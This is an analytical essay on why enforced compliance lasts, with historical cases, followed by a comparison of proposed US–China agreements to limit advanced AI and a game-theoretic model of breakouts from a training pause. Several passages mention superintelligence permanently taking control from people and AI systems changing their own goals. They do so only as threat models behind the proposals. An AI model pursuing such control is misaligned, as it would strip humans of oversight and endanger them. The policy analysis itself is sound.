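Horner, Morelli and Squintani give a theoretical reason to doubt that leverage is always necessary. In their model, a mediator who can only propose self-enforcing agreements prevents as much conflict as an arbitrator who can enforce a decision, provided the mediator manages information well. This result is more reassuring for disputes that arise from private information than for those where the obstacle is a commitment problem.

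### Whether penalties weaken the will to comply

Beardsley's argument is about parties who needed outside inducements to agree. Stephan warns that a penalty or payment may weaken a willingness people already had, an effect economists call crowding out.

The best-known evidence for crowding out comes from day-care centres. For *A Fine is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten private centres in Haifa, Israel, for twenty weeks in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m., and a teacher had to wait with any child collected late. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late pickups. Six centres chosen at random then began to charge 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The centres dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week. The averages below come from the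 published counts.

| Late pickups per centre per week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, fine in force | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, fine dropped | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini could not decide between two explanations. Parents may have feared some unstated penalty, such as losing their child's place, until they learned from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst they would face. Or they may have seen the teacher's patience as a favour they should not abuse, until the fine turned it into a service they could buy.

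Both explanations have parallels among states. A mild sanction can show a government how little the other parties are prepared to do. Some escape clauses are designed to let a government depart from a rule if it compensates the others, which may suit a tariff agreement but would defeat a ban on nuclear weapons.

The experiment is still weak evidence about treaties. The fine was small, and the researchers accept that a large enough one would have cut delays. In Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris, late pickups at 32 municipal centres fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013 after the town introduced a penalty. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, attribute the difference to how the town designed and introduced the penalty. Officials consulted parents, stressed the burden on staff, scaled the charge to the length of the delay and the family's income, and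 could exclude a child as a last resort.

Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, gave similar choices to people recruited online and found that a fine reduced how late they expected to be, though people may not act as they say they will in a questionnaire. Stephan and his co-author, Robert Scott, develop their argument in *The Limits of Leviathan*. In a review of the book, Posner (2007) calls the psychological evidence rather thin and hard to apply to relations between states, since it comes from ordinary social life.

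### Britain and the Atlantic slave trade

Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807 and then spent about sixty years trying to end other countries' slave trades. Its navy captured some 1,600 slave ships and freed about 150,000 Africans. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), by Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape, puts the cost to Britain at nearly 2 percent of national income a year, including lost trade as well as naval spending.

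Brazil was the largest market for enslaved Africans. Under British pressure, it agreed in 1826 to end the trade and passed a law against it in 1831, but officials mostly ignored the law. Traders landed more than 50,000 captives in 1849. The next year, British warships entered Brazilian harbours and seized or burned slave ships. That September, Brazil's parliament passed a stricter law, which the government enforced. Arrivals had fallen to around 1,000 by 1852 and soon stopped altogether.

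British coercion mattered at the start, although some Brazilian politicians already wanted the slave trade to end. The better test of whether compliance would last came after 1869, when Britain repealed the act under which its navy had seized Brazilian ships. Slavery remained legal in Brazil until 1888, so planters could have used newly imported captives for another nineteen years, but the trade did not revive. A mass movement against slavery arose only towards the end of that period, so moral conviction can't be the whole explanation. The Brazilian state had turned its own police and courts against the traders, and planters had found other workers, at first by buying slaves from other parts of the country and later by recruiting European immigrants. Britain's navy could also have come back, so the threat of outside enforcement remained, though it was more distant.

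### Countries that joined the European Union

A country must adopt EU law before it joins the European Union, and the EU can refuse to admit it if it doesn't. That threat disappears once the country is a member. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2017), in *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe*, recall that they had expected compliance to stall or even reverse after the formerly communist states joined.

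The record was much better than that. *Larger and more law abiding?* (Börzel and Sedelmeier, 2017) counts reasoned opinions, the formal notices that the European Commission issues when it cannot settle a suspected breach informally. It compares the annual number for each group of new members with the median for existing members over the first ten years. The twelve countries that joined in 2004 and 2007 generally did better than the older members. Greece, Spain and Portugal, which had joined in the 1980s with similarly weak administrations, did much worse, with more than double the older members' median by their sixth year.

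Börzel and Sedelmeier think the strict conditions the later group had to meet before joining explain the contrast. The effect of those conditions is statistically significant in only some of their models, and the comparison cannot separate the conditions from anything else peculiar to that group. The counts also miss breaches that the Commission never hears about. Later comparisons found that, except in social policy, the new members were no more likely than older ones to copy EU rules into law and then neglect them, though some researchers had suspected them of it.

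The EU's membership conditions may have had a lasting effect through government offices. *Compliance after conditionality* (Sedelmeier 2016) suggests that candidate countries built specialized administrations to put EU law into effect, and that these could keep working after accession. Koh similarly describes officials whose job is to make sure their government complies.

Enforcement had also weakened, though it had not ended. The Commission can still take a government to the EU's court, which can fine it for breaking market rules. Breaches of democratic principles are harder to punish. Under Article 7 of the EU treaty, the other members can suspend a country's voting rights, but only if they all agree that it has committed a serious and persistent breach. Hungary after 2010 and Poland between 2015 and 2023 weakened the independence of their courts, and each promised to block such sanctions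 against the other. Both could still follow most market rules and keep the benefits of membership. The temptation to break democratic rules was also greater, because following them can lead a government to lose power, while following rules on product labels rarely does.

In 2022 the EU instead suspended 55 percent of the development funds set aside for Hungary, according to Il Foglio's *Funds released to Hungary* (2026). Prime Minister Viktor Orbán made partial concessions but kept most of his system until voters removed him on 12 April 2026. His successor, Péter Magyar, had until 31 August to complete a list of reforms or lose €10 billion in recovery money, as The Irish Times' *EU agrees plan to unblock €16bn in frozen funds to Hungary* (2026) reported in May. In October the EU lifted its curbs on another €4.2 billion, according to Euronews' *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary,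 freeing €4.2bn* (2026).

Suspending EU funds did little to change Orbán's policies but gave his successor a strong reason to reform quickly. It is too early to know how much of the reform will last. In *Ungarn erfüllt Bedingungen für Freigabe von EU-Milliarden*, Freund (2026), a Green member of the European Parliament who visited Budapest, judged that the new laws largely met the conditions but cautioned that their effect in practice remains to be seen. The EU may also lose this means of pressure, because Italy's government wants rule-of-law conditions dropped from the EU budget for 2028–34.

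### Germany after 1919 and after 1945

The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and barred it from having tanks, submarines or military aircraft. Allied inspectors oversaw the destruction of large stocks of weapons, though German officers hid what they could. The inspectors left in January 1927 and the last occupying troops left the Rhineland in 1930. By then the German army was secretly training pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union. The League of Nations had the right to send its own investigators but never did. Hitler announced conscription and an air force in March 1935 and sent troops into the Rhineland a year later, and nobody used force to stop him.

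The wish to rearm existed long before the inspectors left, and their departure removed an obstacle to it. Nearly all German parties resented the treaty, which presented Germany's disarmament as the first step towards general arms limits that the other powers never delivered.

After 1945 the Allies went much further. They dissolved the German and Japanese armed forces and occupied both countries. The occupation of Japan ended in 1952 and that of West Germany in 1955, and neither country tried to recover its old military position. West Germany soon had nearly 500,000 soldiers, but it put its combat forces under NATO command and promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Japan's restraint was more striking because it outlasted American support for it. In 1951 the American envoy, John Foster Dulles, pressed Prime Minister Yoshida to build a large army, and Yoshida resisted,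 helped by a constitution that the Americans had drafted. He also had a practical motive, since American protection let Japan spend its money on recovery.

| | Germany after 1918 | West Germany and Japan after 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | The Rhineland only, until 1930 | The whole territory, then foreign bases by agreement |
| Armed forces | The old officer corps survived | The Allies dissolved them, and new forces answered to civilians |
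| Protection | None | NATO for West Germany, an American treaty for Japan |
| Shared enemy | None, and secret cooperation with the Soviet Union | The Soviet Union |

So much changed at once in these cases that we cannot tell how much each difference mattered. Comparing them with East Germany helps a little, because it too had an occupation, new institutions, an alliance and an official enemy. When it became clear in 1989 that Soviet troops would not save the East German government, it fell within months. West Germans could vote their leaders out and were growing richer, and they had reasons of their own to keep what the occupiers had set up.

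The contrast also suggests that coercion does not always crowd out willingness to comply. If it did, the far heavier coercion of 1945 should have left more resentment than that of 1919.

Both countries are now rearming. Germany set up a €100 billion military fund in 2022 and amended its constitution in March 2025 to exempt most defence spending from its debt limit. Japan decided in 2022 to raise defence spending from about 1 percent of national output to 2 percent and to acquire missiles that can strike enemy bases. Both have acted openly, with encouragement from their former occupiers, and neither has sought nuclear weapons, so their rearmament bears little resemblance to Germany's secret rearmament in the 1920s. But they acted after Russia attacked Ukraine and as China's forces grew. This suggests that their earlier restraint depended a good deal on the absence of a pressing threat and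 on American protection, which both now have more reason to doubt.

### After peacekeepers withdraw

Most research on peacekeeping does not separate the years when troops are present from the years after they leave. Nicholas Sambanis's *Short- and Long-Term Effects of United Nations Peace Operations* (2008) does, and finds that missions help considerably in the short term but the benefit fades. Sambanis thinks missions do too little to foster the economic growth that might sustain peace without them. Walter's re-examination of 17 negotiations, in which parties abandoned their agreements when foreign troops left, is consistent with a fading benefit.

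The timing of departures makes the evidence hard to interpret, because the UN prefers to leave places that look safe and some governments expel peacekeepers when they want to fight. In May 1967 Egypt told the UN force in Sinai to leave, and war with Israel began within three weeks. Mali's military government ordered the UN out in 2023, fought the northern rebels as the troops were leaving, and ended the 2015 peace agreement in January 2024. In such cases the move toward war is partly what caused the withdrawal.

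Violence can follow when peacekeepers leave early, as it did in East Timor. Most UN troops left in 2005, and within a year fighting between soldiers and police brought Australian forces back. The UN then stayed until the end of 2012, and the country has remained largely peaceful since. The 2006 violence was internal, however, and did not renew the war with Indonesia. In Liberia, where the UN stayed from 2003 to 2018, an opposition candidate has since won the presidency and taken office peacefully.

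### Where enforced compliance lasted

How long enforcement continued does not distinguish the successes from the failures. Inspectors worked in Germany for about seven years, which is about as long as the Allies occupied Japan. Soviet troops had been in East Germany for more than forty years when its government fell.

Compliance was more likely to continue when the enforcer left behind people with the authority to apply the rule and some reason to want it. Brazil's police after 1850 and the EU-law offices in eastern Europe had that authority. The German army of the 1920s was responsible for carrying out military limits that its officers wanted to escape.

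Compliance also lasted where keeping the rule had become less of a sacrifice. West Germany and Japan could accept limits on their arms because someone else protected them, and Brazilian planters found other labour. The Treaty of Versailles, by contrast, required Germany to stay weak and gave it no ally in return.

In most cases where compliance continued, a milder form of enforcement remained. The EU's court can still impose fines, American troops are still in Germany and Japan, and Britain could have sent its warships back to Brazil. Compliance survived without any enforcer in far fewer cases, and those tended to need little enforcement to begin with.

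The Indonesian province of Aceh is probably the clearest of these cases. The former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari mediated there in 2005, and Beardsley notes that he had no means of changing the parties' incentives. A tsunami and the army's recent gains had already given the rebels reason to settle. Unarmed European and Asian monitors watched the rebels hand in their weapons and left at the end of 2006, the same month a former rebel won the governorship. Under the agreement, Aceh governs itself in most matters and keeps 70 percent of its oil and gas revenue. The war has not resumed.

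## Proposed agreements to limit advanced AI and what each relies on

Several groups have proposed that governments agree to limit advanced AI. Most worry about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Companies train today's AI systems on data instead of writing their behaviour directly, and nobody can be certain how a system will act in situations unlike its training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a superintelligence built this way could permanently take control from people and would plausibly cause human extinction. They think companies are not on track to solve alignment, the problem of giving AI systems goals that match human interests, before someone builds a superintelligence.

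Experts disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI outperformed people at every task. Governments that don't fear extinction may still want limits, because AI could cause mass unemployment or help terrorists make biological weapons. A rival's progress could also threaten to shift the balance of power quickly, and Powell expects a declining state to consider attacking in that situation.

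The United States and China matter most to these agreements because they have most of the leading AI developers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both stopped but nobody else did, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. They expect that the two together could bring in nearly every other state, through benefits such as access to AI infrastructure or, if necessary, through sanctions. Taiwan and the Netherlands also matter as suppliers. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits on them.

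### What each proposal would forbid

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, published a draft treaty in November 2025. It limits the computation used to train an AI model, counted in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site.

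An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at a precision often used for training. At half that speed, 16 H100s would take about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach the upper one in less than six hours. The treaty therefore depends heavily on finding large collections of chips.

The upper threshold is low by recent standards. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train its R1 model, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B. People could keep using existing models, but no company could train a new one on that scale. Better algorithms and data allow companies to train more capable models with the same amount of computation every year, so a fixed threshold would become less restrictive over time. For this reason the draft also bans research that advances AI towards superintelligence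 or makes the treaty harder to verify.

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. The group offers this detailed scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Data centres continue to grow, but the governments deliberately slow improvements in algorithms, whereas MIRI's draft restricts both. The scenario also describes a stricter alternative, Plan S, which one of its writers says might be better than Plan A.

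*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, reviews earlier ideas and recommends a third kind of agreement, a conditional AI safety treaty that would ban nothing in advance. Companies that wanted to train a model using more than a set amount of computation would have to let auditors examine the model, the company's security against theft and its management. The auditors could order a pause if they judged the risk unacceptable. Governments would have to commit to much less at the start, but how much the treaty would restrain anyone depends on how much risk the auditors accept.

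*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on threats instead of a treaty. They expect that if a state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt, first by hacking its training runs and, if that failed, perhaps by bombing its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes relations between the main AI powers. The threats are aimed only at bids for dominance, so ordinary AI development could continue. Whether such threats would be stable is disputed. The three also want governments to track advanced chips as carefully as enriched uranium, to keep them away from terrorists and hostile states.

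An earlier proposal, *A Narrow Path* (2024) by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would give a single multinational laboratory a monopoly on the most advanced AI work and place limits on everyone else. This would remove the race between national projects, but the members would have to share the technology they most want to keep from each other.

### How long the limits would last

The halt in MIRI's draft has no end date. It would last until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which Scher and colleagues say could take decades. The two governments would have to agree that this point had come. A government that thought it could win a race would have reason to declare the problem solved early, and its rival would have reason to doubt that claim.

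A delay until about 2040 has the usual weakness of a fixed-term treaty, because both governments would have more reason to prepare for a race in the late 2030s. One reader who discussed the plan with its writers thought they expected the treaty to collapse eventually. On that reading, the plan succeeds if alignment research gets far enough ahead before then, so the treaty has to last for years rather than generations.

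Under the conditional treaty, the audits would continue indefinitely, and a pause would presumably last until the company had reduced the risk. Deterrence by sabotage lasts only as long as each side believes that the other could find and damage a secret project. That belief could change quickly if companies spread their training over many small sites or buried it underground.

### Who would check, and who would act on a breach

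Scher and colleagues assume the parties will not trust each other. A technical body would coordinate the checks, but the United States and China could each verify compliance independently. Intelligence agencies and police would look for chips by combining sales records, satellite-style monitoring of power use, surprise inspections and reports from whistleblowers. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips to see whether they were running existing models or training new ones. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of this checking.

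Research is harder to inspect than chips because it leaves fewer physical traces. The draft relies on whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. In the discussion of Plan A, one critic argued that limits on data centres might not be enough, since researchers could discover and publish an algorithm that produces superintelligence on modest hardware. He wanted governments to restrict the sharing of new methods, as they do for nuclear weapons. Other readers answered that most progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power. Kokotajlo wants the ideas to be public, and one of the plan's writers replied that secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if only the two governments knew of such an algorithm, each could run it without the other's knowledge.

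An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern MIRI's treaty. The coalition could use export controls, sanctions and visa bans against other states, and could disrupt a project that still went ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe similar disruption, but in their account the powers threaten each other, whereas under the treaty the two strongest AI powers would act together against a third.

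The conditional treaty would let a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, pause development. Such a network has existed since 2024, but it has no power over companies, and China was not a founding member. An American institute could stop an American company only if its government allowed it, so the treaty would still depend on the American and Chinese governments.

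### What each proposal relies on

The table sorts the proposals by the four explanations of why settlements last.

| Proposal | The parties' own interests | Enforcement from outside | Terms that change incentives | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Both powers must fear superintelligence more than they want to build it first | The two powers act against other states, but nobody stands above them | Chip tracking, inspections and a ban on some research | Small, though whistleblowers must believe in the ban |
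| Plan A | Both governments must prefer delay | Nobody stands above the two governments | Slower progress in algorithms and open research | Small |
| Conditional treaty | Governments must prefer a pause to a model their auditors call dangerous | Auditors can order a pause, if governments obey | Audits above a set amount of computation | Some, through shared technical standards |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Each state must fear attack more than it values dominance | None | Few, mainly steps that make threats clearer | None |

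All four proposals depend on the interests of the United States and China. MIRI's draft does the most to supplement those interests with treaty terms. MIRI accepts that verification could leak sensitive information, the same problem that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control, and that the treaty would give up the American lead in AI. It also says that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist.

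### Talks between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, though on a much smaller scale than any of these proposals. The talks grew out of trade negotiations. On 20 September 2026 Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The offer did not include export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first dialogue on AI, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

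Presidents Trump and Xi endorsed the idea at their Washington summit later that week. They agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round by November, and to open a channel for incidents. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so they are not necessarily about the systems MIRI wants to prevent. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that neither side had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel. Some have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The hotline was agreed in June 1963, less than two months before a partial ban on nuclear tests but nine years before the first limits on missiles, so it is a poor guide to how soon limits on AI might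 follow.

Bessent set out what the Americans wanted on 10 November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

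The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account is vaguer. Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which cites the state news agency Xinhua. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned no specific limits on military systems. It is also unclear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. The new understanding is broader than the one President Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which was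 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

These understandings are shallow by Downs and colleagues' measure, since neither army has said that it would have to change anything. Meanwhile, competition has intensified over the chips that a treaty would have to control. In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The Daily Jagran's *Trump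 Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. It is unclear whether the round took place as planned or what it produced. Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026), written three days before that date, suggested that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

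Chinese advisers have shown little interest in a general slowdown. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who run the American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, called for more caution in essays published on 30 November. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, answered at a forum in Hong Kong that development comes first, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, proposed safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. Neither man speaks for the government. Their position is closer to the conditional treaty than to MIRI's halt.

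## Whether the United States and China could keep an AI agreement by mutual interest

An AI agreement between the United States and China would have to be self-enforcing. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out when that is possible. The paper models a three-year pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop making their AI systems more capable but continue safety research. In this model, a breakout is a secret return to full-speed development.

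### What each side gains by pausing and by cheating

In Gan's example, each country values its survival at 1 and control of the strategic balance at another 4. The two split control evenly if both pause or both race, but if one races and the other does not respond, the first gains full control. A catastrophe, such as losing control of an AI system, destroys everything either side values. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

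| What a country does | Risk of catastrophe | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses, and so does its rival (C) | 10% | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Breaks out while its rival pauses (T) | 20% | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Races, and so does its rival (R) | 40% | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Pauses while its rival breaks out (S) | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoners' dilemma, since 3.2 beats 2.5 and 1.0 beats 0.6. Without monitoring, both countries race and get 1.0.

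Monitoring helps because a country that discovers a breakout in time can restart its own programme. It would want to, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. The cheater then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If the chance of timely discovery is q, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2q on average, so complying is at least as good once q reaches about 32 percent.

Discoveries arrive at random, at an average rate of m per month. The chance of at least one within a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw), so a 32 percent chance requires m × w to be 0.383. With a 12-month window, m must be 0.032, or an average of one discovery every 31 months. To account for monitoring, Gan subtracts 27 × m, or 0.86, from each country's payoff. That leaves each with 1.64, still well above the 1.0 it would get from a race.

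Each country values the agreement at 1.5 more than a race, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. This limits m, the monthly rate of discovery, to 0.056, or one discovery every 18 months. At that rate, the window has to be at least 0.383 / 0.056 months, which Gan calculates as 6.89. If the window is any shorter, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs more than the agreement is worth.

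### Why the time to respond shrinks

The window starts at 12 months because the follower would need that long to catch up with a leader that had stopped. At first, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from picking up the leader's methods. As the gap closes, the follower has less left to copy, so the last stretch depends on its own research and is slow.

But both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute makes research twice as fast. After two years, a secret programme would do its own research four times as fast as at the start. The visible gap between the countries would not have changed, but the follower could close it in less than half the time.

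| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Discoveries needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. By month 24, the countries could still deter a breakout, but doing so would leave each with 0.70, and they would rather race. In Powell's models of preventive war, the parties can see power shifting, whereas here the visible balance stays the same and only the speed of a possible breakout changes.

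Gan varies the assumptions to see how much the date moves.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Restarting takes one month after a discovery | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
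| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The countries are equal, and a 6-month lead is decisive | Never starts |

The model stops at month 31.8 because after that the pause would end before a breakout could succeed. Matched safety research makes the pause itself safer, and Gan's simulations suggest that it would cut the remaining risk by about a third. If the 10 percent risk in the example falls to 6.8 percent, cooperation is worth 2.6, cheating is less tempting, and each side will pay more for monitoring. A window of 5.44 months is then enough.

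Equal rivals are a harder case because a breakout puts the cheater ahead at once. The outcome then depends on how long a lead the cheater needs before the other side can no longer recover.

Twelve months may be too long an estimate for the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate six, and at that figure Gan's agreement would never start. If monitoring cost half as much, the necessary window would fall to 3.45 months and an agreement could begin, but it might not last long. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up. In that case, Gan's formulas give about five months of agreement even with the cheaper monitoring, while the pause in Plan A is meant to last five years.

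The two governments could also make the window shrink more slowly by limiting how much compute each adds. In Gan's equations, the window shrinks only because research capacity grows, so a freeze on new chips would hold it at 12 months. But unlike a pause in training, a freeze would restrict the ordinary commercial use of AI, and governments that accept a pause might not also accept a freeze.

### What the model leaves out

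Gan acknowledges that the values assigned to survival and control are not based on evidence, and presents the dates as illustrations. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust, because it holds in every variant that starts with a window.

Gan's definition of a successful breakout, in which the follower wins once it passes the leader's frozen position, is also open to question. In the same simulation, even a leader that never noticed the breakout would restart on schedule after three years and still reach the final stage of development first. If only finishing first mattered, a breakout by the follower would achieve little, and a breakout by the leader would be the main danger.

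Even a working agreement would give each side limited protection. At the cheapest level of monitoring, a breakout would still succeed 68 percent of the time, and only the risk of failure would deter it. If the two countries spent their whole gain from the agreement on monitoring, they would have a 49 percent chance of catching a breakout at the start of the pause. Monitoring would have to be more than 70 percent cheaper to raise that chance to 90 percent. As in Healey's remark about the American nuclear guarantee, a chance of discovery that deters a rival may not be enough to reassure a country's own generals.

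Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium, because a country that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too, however good the treaty. At the minimum level of monitoring, a government is indifferent between complying and cheating even when it is certain that the other side will comply, so the slightest doubt would lead it to race. If the two countries raise m from 0.032 to 0.040 at the start of the pause, each will comply as long as it is at least 64 percent sure that the other will, so some spending beyond the minimum would be worthwhile.

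Gan's cost of monitoring covers only resources. It omits the danger that inspectors learn things useful in a war, which Coe and Vaynman found to be central to arms control. That danger is probably large for AI. In a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control, because its military and civilian uses are too entangled to check one without exposing the other. Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 per unit, and the agreement fails at the outset if that cost exceeds 47. A loss of secrecy that each side valued at three-quarters of the inspection bill would therefore be enough to prevent it.

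Gan also assumes that every detected violation is real. Suppose that a rival breaks out of the agreement in one year out of ten, and that intelligence agencies raise the alarm in 80 percent of those years and in 10 percent of the others. More than half of their alarms would then be false, and each false alarm could end an agreement that both sides were keeping. But Gan models a single decision, and governments that expected their relationship to continue would have more reason to comply.

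### How dangerous each government thinks AI is

A small change in beliefs about danger can help the agreement more than a large change in the cost of monitoring. The key belief is how much risk a country sees in advancing alone while its rival has stopped. The next table varies that risk in Gan's formulas and holds everything else constant.

| Perceived risk of a lone breakout | Payoff from an unanswered breakout | Response window needed (months) | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
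|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3.45 | 8.8 | About 11 |
| 20% (Gan's example) | 3.20 | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| 25% | 2.95 | 4.7 | About 29 |
| 30% | 2.70 | 2.3 | As far as the model goes |
| 34% | 2.50 | None | As far as the model goes |

At a risk of 34 percent, a breakout is worth 0.66 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.5, the same as mutual restraint. Above that risk, each country prefers to pause if the other does, and the prisoners' dilemma becomes an assurance game. Neither country then needs to be deterred from breaking out, but each still needs to be convinced that the other will pause. If both governments put the risk at 40 percent, each would pause without any monitoring once it was two-thirds sure that the other would.

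Several writers think the race already has this form. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the usual case for racing defeats itself. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it risks both war and loss of control, so states that care most about survival should prefer to cooperate. Abraham, Kavner and Moon are more cautious in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). In their model, countries speed up when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the risk is greater, cooperation becomes more stable, but both countries may still race.

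Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, try to say how bad a catastrophe has to look. They assume that a racing country that wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control, and they measure the harm against the benefit of winning safely. For two equal countries in a contest where the winner takes everything, their formulas give two thresholds:

- If losing control would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good, both race.
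- If it would be more than about 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does.

The United States and China face an assurance game between the two thresholds. If the loser kept 30 percent of the benefits, the thresholds would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

A government that expected human extinction would put the harm far above 8.9, so the model implies that it should pause even on its own. This conclusion depends on a loose definition of pausing. In the model, a country that pauses still has an 18 percent chance of beating an equal rival that races, so the pause is more like careful development than a halt.

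*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion from a different assumption. It assumes that a country that waits does nothing to reduce the danger, because its rival carries on. Since the disaster is equally likely either way, its size doesn't affect the decision, and even a terrified government deploys its system. Fear therefore leads to restraint only if restraint makes the world safer. An agreement can link restraint to safety by making one side's pause a condition of the other's.

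Gan shows that too much fear can also undermine an agreement. In the scenario that supplied many of the model's inputs, a race carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, not 40. A leader that discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than join such a race, so its threat to restart would be empty, and no amount of monitoring could deter the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race would look survivable enough to make the threat believable, and the agreement could hold from then until month 10.4. In the milder scenario, where a race carries a 28 percent risk, the threat is believable from the first day, but the benefit of avoiding the race is so small that it would make only about three days of cooperation worthwhile for the two countries.

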